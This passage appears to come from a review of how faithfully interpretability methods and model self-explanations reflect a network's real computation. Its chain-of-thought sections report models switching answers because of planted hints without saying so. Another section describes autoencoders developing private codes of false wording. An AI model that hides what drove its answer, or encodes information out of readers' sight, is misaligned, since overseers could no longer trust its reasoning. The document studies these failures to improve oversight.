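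Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction gives a replacement model. The largest one for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest cases. This is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for each prompt. They keep the original's attention patterns and add the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, back into each layer. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but it would do so however inaccurate the transcoder was, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) is always y.

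The explanation is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active units, the errors and the possible outputs, and each edge shows how much one node contributes to another. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another leads from Michael Jordan to basketball. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't explain anything that comes from them.

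The graph also takes the attention patterns as given. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a unit that was active after the letter B in the question. It left out how the model selected 1945 as the right year, because that computation happened in attention.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Graph completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and units instead of errors, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for graph completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

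The replacement score favours short paths. Suppose a graph is a chain of three steps, and errors supply 20% of the input at each step. Graph completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. If a single unit connected the prompt directly to the output, with errors still supplying 20% of the input, both scores would be 0.8, even if the original network used three steps. Researchers still use these scores to compare transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports higher replacement and completeness scores as evidence that its design finds more complete circuits.

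### A unit for a single data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example of a transcoder inventing a mechanism. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the layer's own neurons almost exactly.

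Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear repeatedly, in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a unit that detects p and outputs p:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

For example, if λ = 1 and b = 2, then p·x = 3 when x = p, so the unit outputs exactly p. The unit stays off unless the first three numbers add up to more than 2, which rarely happens for other inputs.

The sparsity penalty favours learning this unit. Handling p the way the layer does takes three active units, one for each 1, but the new unit can give the right output alone, with a smaller penalty. The ordinary units for those three numbers shift so that they stay off at p. Olah found that such units appear when the repetition and the penalty are together strong enough. The unit would be a correct part of the explanation if the original layer had memorised p, but this layer treats p like any other input.

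Checking the output at p doesn't reveal the problem, but checking the slopes does. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are

| | Original: change in input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | New unit: change in input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
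| Effect on output 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer returns (0.9, 1, 1) for these numbers, but the new unit gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah therefore added a training penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians. Computing them in full is expensive, so the penalty is

‖J_original v − J_transcoder v‖²

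where v is a random direction. On average, this is proportional to the full difference. The penalty removed the unit for p, although the ordinary units for its three numbers remained slightly off.

Olah calls the note very preliminary and gives two reasons for caution about the penalty. First, a transcoder can satisfy it with units that have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the output. Second, a perfect match to the network's Jacobian may be undesirable. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain side effects that an explanation should leave out.

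### Slopes in larger models

Something like the unit for p may occur in ordinary language models. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe transcoders that add numbers using units for particular cases, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them by a more general method. The case-by-case units give the right sums but miss that structure.

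They also compared Jacobians in the 18-layer model and found that the match seemed to get worse as transcoders got larger, even though larger transcoders usually predict a layer's output more accurately. The limit on active units is part of the problem, because a transcoder with 50 active units can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the original layer may respond in many more.

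Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured the match in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The cosine similarity between the Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Nearly all of that similarity came from units that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining units alone reached only about 0.05.

They also built a simpler substitute that kept only each layer's most active neurons and applied a small trained correction. It predicted the layers' outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but it preserved the whole model's predictions better. So some of what transcoders reproduce must have little effect on the model's predictions.

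Because of Olah's point about side effects, a similarity of 0.3 doesn't show that most of the transcoder is wrong. Korznikov and colleagues provide a clearer comparison, using a sparse model whose true units are known. Their transcoder's outputs were very accurate, with a normalised error of only 0.01, even though the vectors its units wrote had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones.

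### A step that disappears

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out a step that the network uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this with a network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and the researchers set the weights by hand, so they know every step:

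First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. Each true XOR therefore adds 1 to the sum, and the final answer i is 1 only when both XORs are true.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer units never switched on, and eight first-layer units produced every output. Four of these each switched on for one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four detected a false XOR and cancelled the corresponding values. A per-layer transcoder was just as accurate, but its second-layer units read e, f, g and h, as the real network does.

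Changing an intermediate value shows the difference. Suppose a and c are true and b and d are false, so e, g and i are all 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer uses it, the real network's answer falls to 0. The cross-layer explanation has no path from e to i, so it implies the answer will stay at 1.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the cost of an active unit is proportional to

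tanh(s × activity × length of all its output vectors joined together)

where s is a constant and tanh is a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1. Suppose s and the activity are both 1. A unit that writes a vector of length 1 to one layer costs tanh(1), or about 0.76. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to another layer, the joined vector has length √2, and the cost rises only to 0.89. Activating a new unit in the second layer would cost another 0.76, about six times as much as the extra output. In a design that only limits the number of active units, such as Cross-Layer TopK, the extra output is free.

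This example is unusually easy to turn into a list of cases. With ten XOR pairs joined by AND, the two-step method would need 21 neurons, but a list of the inputs with a true answer would need 1,024 units. The penalty wouldn't prevent such a long list, because it applies only to active units, but the transcoder might not have enough units to hold it. The toy model therefore shows that the training objective can favour skipping a step, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large network.

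### Early layers and a software licence

The researchers looked for signs of skipped steps in two ordinary language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the top output came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but was spread fairly evenly across layers in per-layer graphs.

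A cross-layer transcoder that skips steps would shift the graph towards the early layers. Merging duplicates, which these transcoders are meant to do, would also cause this shift, for example when one early unit correctly replaces seven copies of "Copenhagen".

In a case study on Gemma 2, the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph includes units for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with units for words about selling. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent of the verb units, and in it the model appears to have simply memorised the text.

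When the researchers suppressed the verb units, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". This had a similar effect on an invented licence, so the units seem to capture something general that the model can use. But nobody knows the true circuit for this sentence. The model might mostly rely on memory, in which case the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer graph could contain steps that matter little.

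Shabalin and Piotrowski report a preliminary result from two cross-layer transcoders. The more a unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The pattern could also arise because these units represent concepts the network spreads over many neurons, so it is weaker evidence than the XOR network, where the missing step is known.

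### Does a skipped step matter if every output is right?

Some people think an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. By that standard, the XOR transcoder's unfaithfulness doesn't matter, because its training data included every input the network can receive. Others object that the graph was supposed to show how the network reached its answer, and that matching outputs aren't enough to establish this, as the example of the sorting algorithms showed.

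Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction. Behavioural faithfulness means the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, while explanatory faithfulness means it also matches the model's internal steps. Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate activations the explanation gives to match the model's closely at every layer.

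The XOR transcoder meets that definition because it reproduces e, f, g, h and i for every input. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi later describe explanatory faithfulness as a match in causal structure at each stage, and the transcoder fails this because it computes i without using e, f, g or h. The second description seems closer to what they mean by matching steps. Olah suggests that two sorting algorithms would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step. That inference is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder, because it can produce the correct later values without computing them from the earlier ones.

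The disagreement partly depends on what counts as a new input. If a change inside the network counts, such as setting e to 0, the skipped step leads to a wrong prediction. The substitute model is good enough for someone who only wants the network's answers to the 16 inputs, but it could badly mislead a developer who plans to edit an intermediate value.

Researchers can test an attribution graph by changing its units and checking how the original model responds. In one experiment, they suppressed a unit for Texas and activated one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this test is partly independent of the substitute model, because the original model produces the answer and a bad substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

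Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs predicted such effects fairly well over short distances. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first unit. When they changed a unit in both the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. They also warn that their method almost guarantees the direct effect of one unit on the next, so the test is whether the later effects follow.

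Even a successful test of this kind could miss the skipped step in the XOR network. Suppressing the first-layer unit that recognises a true case would remove both the intermediate values and the final answer, as the graph predicts. To find the skipped step, a researcher would have to change e alone in the original network, and the graph gives no reason to try that.

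## What do tests of explanations written in words miss?

To test a written explanation such as "I refused the loan because of the repayment record", a researcher first has to work out what it implies about the model's behaviour, because, unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't identify particular units to change. Language models now write many such explanations, called self-explanations, of their own answers.

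### Taking away the words that supposedly mattered

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) checked whether a model's later answers agreed with its explanations. In one version, they asked a chat model which words to remove from a film review so that nobody could tell whether it was positive. They blacked out those words and gave the review to the model in a new conversation, where it was allowed to answer "unknown". The explanation passed this self-consistency check if the model could no longer classify the review. The check is a yes-or-no form of comprehensiveness, and it works on commercial models that return text but no probabilities.

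Another version used counterfactuals. Llama 2 rejected a job applicant with a biology degree, and the researchers asked it for an edit of at most five words that would change its answer. It changed the biology degree to a computer science degree. In a new conversation, it accepted the edited CV, so the explanation passed. The test used a new conversation because the model might otherwise have changed its answer just to fit the request.

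The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. For film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful type for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral, and blacked-out reviews for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't trust self-explanations in general. Those models are long out of date, but the check has the same weaknesses with any model.

A model could pass by blacking out the entire review, although the researchers never saw this happen. A counterfactual can also pass while leaving out something important. An experimental hiring system at Amazon, reported in 2018, counted phrases such as "women's chess club" against applicants. Suppose the rejected CV had also mentioned a women's chess club, and that deleting "women's" alone would have changed the answer. The edit to the degree would still pass, and the applicant would not learn about the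 bias.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

A more demanding test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed an observer a model's answer to one question and asked the observer to predict its answer to a similar one, with and without the model's explanation. Their score is

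normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer predicts 80% of cases correctly without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations misled the observer.

The observers were five language models. The question pairs came from seven datasets, 1,000 from each, on subjects such as heart disease, employee turnover, and moral dilemmas. Most pairs were records that differed in at most two features, so the second question described a realistic case rather than an artificial edit of the first.

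Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, and explanations from every model raised accuracy. The increases ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

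| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that a model's explanations draw on information about itself that an outsider can't see. The difference is consistent but small. An outsider's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the score seems to come from guessing well how language models treat such cases.

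The average also hides some very bad explanations. Between 5.8% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (the smallest Qwen 3) of a model's explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 7.7%. In one dilemma, it was told that a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, so its explanation had left out the one feature that decided both answers, the sex of the victims.

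A serious influence on a model's answers can be too rare to affect the score much. Suppose observers predict 800 of 1,000 answers correctly without explanations and 870 with them. The explanations remove 70 of the 200 errors, a gain of 35%. Suppose too that the model treats some applicants differently because of their religion, but this changes only five of the 1,000 answers. Explanations that mentioned this could raise the gain to 37.5% at most. If no pair of questions differed in the applicant's religion, mentioning it might not raise the gain at all. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that such an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

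### Rebuilding the activations from the text

Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to translate activations into English and back. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, measured by

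variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they then found examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

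But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require the text's meaning to be related to the activations. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative:

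grounding of a claim = reconstruction score with the original claim − score with the changed claim

This score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.84. But when Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2.1%, because in a control the test recovered only 28% of the topics that the activations encoded. The score stayed high under paraphrasing but dropped sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it mostly measures whether the description has the right gist.

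Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on stories built from templates, so the right description was always known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For example, a verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and its reconstructor would learn to turn "mirror" into the activations for a lamp. Like a rationale that encodes the answer, such text carries information beyond its plain meaning. With an independent reconstructor, the share of grounded claims in the coded parts fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded.

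Private codes may be less of a problem in large autoencoders. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated descriptions into French, paraphrased them and shuffled their points, reconstruction got only slightly worse, whereas translation would probably have made a private code unreadable.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model being explained. During its training, extra predictors read chosen facts from its activations, which pushes the model to keep those facts easy to extract. On the template stories, explanations from new autoencoders then gave the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words the verbaliser listed as present in the text were actually there, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly, was much better than the verbaliser at identifying which words were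 present.

The remedy covers only facts that the developer chose in advance, and it can't help an auditor who receives a finished model. It shows which facts the activations store, but not whether the model uses them. When Dingeto replaced activations that held the chosen facts, the tested model's behaviour barely changed.

### Useful descriptions full of false details

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, compared the claims in descriptions with the text the model had been reading. In four released autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Another language model, given the same descriptions, answered questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79% to 86% accuracy. Lek, Xia and colleagues also trained three autoencoders of their own,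 and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of unsupported claims in the autoencoders they trained.

The reconstruction score can also fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best guess is no more accurate than before. Lek and colleagues therefore give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the copy could be a distorted "up" or "right", the description helps by ruling out "up". With this change, the share of unsupported claims fell from 78% to 61% for one model and by 9 to 12 points for two others, though most claims were still unsupported.

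A claim that is false of the text could still be true of the model's computation. If the text is a baking recipe and the description mentions dogs, the model might have been representing dogs, though this is unlikely. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls such claims "implausible" instead of false. For the same reason, checking a description against the text can't settle whether it is faithful to the model.

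Better reconstruction doesn't always make descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked scores on several practical tests during training. All the scores improved at first, but the descriptions later got worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem or when a book was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Still, Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay, so the descriptions can reveal things the model doesn't report when asked.

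Explanations written in words are less good at revealing causes. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to ordinary prompts and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked another language model to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with descriptions from an autoencoder than with the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

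### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is only partly a post-hoc explanation, because the text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer and can therefore affect that answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but can also continue long after the model has settled on an answer.

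To test whether the reasoning leaves something out, researchers plant an influence in the prompt. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." *CRoS* (2026) uses questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that point to a wrong answer, and calculates

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning admits the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

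If hints change a model's answers on 40 of 100 questions and its explanations mention the hint's influence in 10 of those cases, the acknowledgment rate is 25%. This rate excludes the other 60 questions, even if the hint made the model less confident in its original answer.

The main 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen, Benton and others, used six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reuses these hints, which include a professor's opinion, a claim that the model previously chose the hinted answer, and hidden data that appears to contain the answer key. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) says the 2025 study showed that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influence them.

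Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result with three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning didn't mention the hint. But they object to calling this reasoning unfaithful, because a short text can't include everything that affected a large computation, so the reasoning may be incomplete without being false.

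Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, they took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present and attached it to the question without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the original reasoning)

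For the professor's hint, this value was above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the reasoning helped produce the answer, but someone who reads a plausible argument for B won't learn that the model would have chosen A without the professor's opinion.

They also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For one model with the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses, which they take as a sign that a single response is merely incomplete. This is weaker evidence, because the chance rises with k even if mentions are random. If each response had an independent 13.4% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of 16 did, but a user normally sees only one response.

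All these rates depend on what the judge counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge, and it found only 31% of the mentions that people found. Some of the reasoning they classified as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it. Their conclusions held when they repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

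Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first circulated in 2025) that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, but they want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. The two groups mainly disagree about how much it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Both want researchers to check reasoning by other means, which is not yet routine. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading AI developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

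Training can make a model rely more on information that its explanations omit. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model was trained on arithmetic problems that came with a usually reliable hint. It increasingly followed the hint even when the hint was wrong, but seldom mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Four changes to the training made it mention the hint much more often.

However, a model that learns to mention planted hints may not explain its other answers any better. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method from Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 percentage points in hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the placement of a cue also affects the result. Mayne and colleagues note that stronger models follow hints less often, which leaves fewer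 changed answers to study.

A model's activations may reveal a hint's influence when its written reasoning doesn't. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read all of it, and after the reasoning they did better. Bazzani and Mossing had less success when they tried to tell from autoencoder descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the autoencoder helped.

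## How can an omission be found when the model's true reasons are unknown?

In the hint experiments, the researchers knew what an explanation should mention because they had put the hint in the prompt. Researchers also know this when they plant a mechanism in the model itself, as Zhou and Shah did with their added sentences.

### Planting a mistake

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) trained text classifiers to make a particular mistake. In their example, someone changes the label of every review that mentions cotton candy to positive and trains a classifier on the altered data. The classifier then labels "This cotton candy ruined my day" as positive, and a faithful explanation should point to the words "cotton candy".

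Sippy and colleagues made each stain from two randomly chosen words, and gave every review containing both words the label that had been rarer among those reviews. They trained five kinds of classifier on reviews of films, phones and books, and kept a classifier only if it agreed with the stain on at least 90% of the affected reviews. They then generated explanations for test reviews whose label the stain had changed, and counted how many of the two words appeared among the top one to five features.

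LIME and SHAP have been compared with a greedy method that repeatedly removes the word whose removal changes the output most. The greedy method was best or close to best on most of the black-box classifiers tested, but LIME and SHAP did better on decision trees.

This surprised Sippy and colleagues, because the stain depends on two words together and the greedy method doesn't consider combinations. But the stain works like the AND lending model, so removing one word at a time should find both. If either word had been enough by itself, as with OR, the greedy method would probably have done much worse.

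Data staining can reveal that an explanation leaves out a feature, but not that it leaves out an interaction between features. If the stain consists of two words, an explanation that names both gets a perfect score, even if it doesn't show whether the classifier needs both or only one.

The test also assumes that the classifier learned the intended rule. If two words always occur together, the classifier may use only one of them, and an explanation that correctly names only that word will score lower. Sippy and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over several stains. They calculate that the chance of one explainer being unlucky and another lucky on all n stains is 1/4ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for the five stains they used in each setting. However, an explainer only has to be unlucky on more stains than its rival to score lower. If the words are perfectly correlated and the two explainers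 are equally good, each has a 38% chance of scoring lower than the other over five stains.

### Building a network around a circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) planted whole circuits. They started with a short program and assigned each of its steps to a component of a new network. During training, they ran the program on an input b but replaced the result of one step with its value for another input, s. They made the same swap in the network and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

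These swaps never touch the components outside the circuit, so those components can still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2. The assigned component could compute this correctly while one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. Swapping the assigned component's signal always gives the right answer, but swapping the signal of the component that adds x gives 3b + 2 + s − b. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the spare components' signals too, and add a second penalty:

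strictness loss = Σ Loss(correct output for b, network's output for b with a spare component's signal from s), summed over pairs of inputs b and s

Researchers have built 86 small networks with known circuits, 85 from programs and one from a simplified indirect-object circuit. Because the circuits are known, a researcher can see exactly which connections a discovery method missed. ACDC found the circuits significantly better than plain EAP, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Geng and colleagues used ten of these networks to show that faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits.

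Even this ground truth has gaps. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the circuit affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may be "not entirely true", or that zero ablation may be unreliable. The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to send the same signal for every input. If that signal is always 5, swapping in the signal from another input changes nothing, but replacing the 5 with 0 can change the output.

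### Are planted mechanisms easier to find?

Planted mechanisms are usually strong, because researchers discard any model that hasn't learned them properly or train it further. Sippy and colleagues required 90% agreement with the stain, and Gupta and colleagues trained their main networks until every swap gave the right output on the validation data. A natural mechanism might be weak, spread over many components, or active on only a few inputs. The InterpBench networks also perform one task each, while a language model performs many. An explanation method that finds planted mechanisms could therefore miss natural ones.

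Gupta and colleagues argue that failure is more informative, because a method that can't find the circuit in such a small network won't work on a large one. This is plausible but not certain, because their networks had very small gradients, possibly due to the strict training. Such gradients may handicap gradient-based methods in a way that an ordinary network wouldn't.

How hard a planted mechanism is to find also seems to depend on how researchers plant it. Circuits appeared harder to find in the trained InterpBench networks than in the mostly zero-weight networks that a compiler wrote directly from the same programs. Researchers can't directly compare planted mechanisms with natural ones, because they don't know the natural ones.

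### A cue that nobody suspects

Researchers who plant a mechanism know what to look for, but someone using an ordinary model may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty, so that a network trained to estimate bone age learned to use the tag. The other cues they planted were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

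To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then switched more than 85% of them to the class associated with the cue, the researchers counted it as relying on the cue. If it switched fewer than 10% for every cue and class, they counted it as normal.

When an X-ray contained the tag, attributions from the network that relied on the tag highlighted it. Their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical pictures. But attributions from a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

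The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median answers for a classifier that relied on a planted cue.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible cues | Warned about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
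| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful even without a warning, but only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier. Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on concepts the user has listed, so they can't reveal a cue that isn't on the list. When the list for the bone-age networks contained only medical concepts, the scores didn't differ significantly between the normal network and the one that relied on the tag.

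*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown cues after all. It compares explanations from models with and without the cue, but a developer who doesn't suspect a cue is unlikely to have a second model without it.

### When an explanation should change

Even without knowing a model's true reasons, a tester may be able to tell when an explanation should change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and others proposed replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. This destroys what the network learned, so an attribution that stays the same can't have depended on that learning. Such attributions are a realistic concern, because Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) that a simple edge detector produces pictures resembling several methods' attributions without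 using the network at all.

If an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized, this shows only that it depends on the weights in some way. SHAP's values would normally change, but SHAP gives (0.5, 0.5) for both AND and OR. Replacing AND with OR is a more demanding test, since the applicant needs an explanation that tells the two apart.

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) compared models of similar accuracy. They trained 85 models to predict house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. In metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown, the tester checks relations that should hold when the input changes. The table shows how often five such relations failed.

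| Expected relation | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
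| Changing a feature rated irrelevant has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The fourth relation is the most useful for finding omissions. Roughly a quarter to a third of the features that SHAP or LIME rated irrelevant still noticeably changed the prediction or the explanation, so a reader who ignored those features would be misled. Spieker and colleagues caution that the explainer may not be at fault, because every feature may matter to some extent, or a low-ranked feature may matter only in combination with others.

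The third relation tests whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. SHAP ranked different features first for two models in 10% to 12% of comparisons, but the models' sensitivities usually didn't match, so many of these differences may come from SHAP. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model. The models may have relied on the same feature, or LIME may have failed to show the differences between them.

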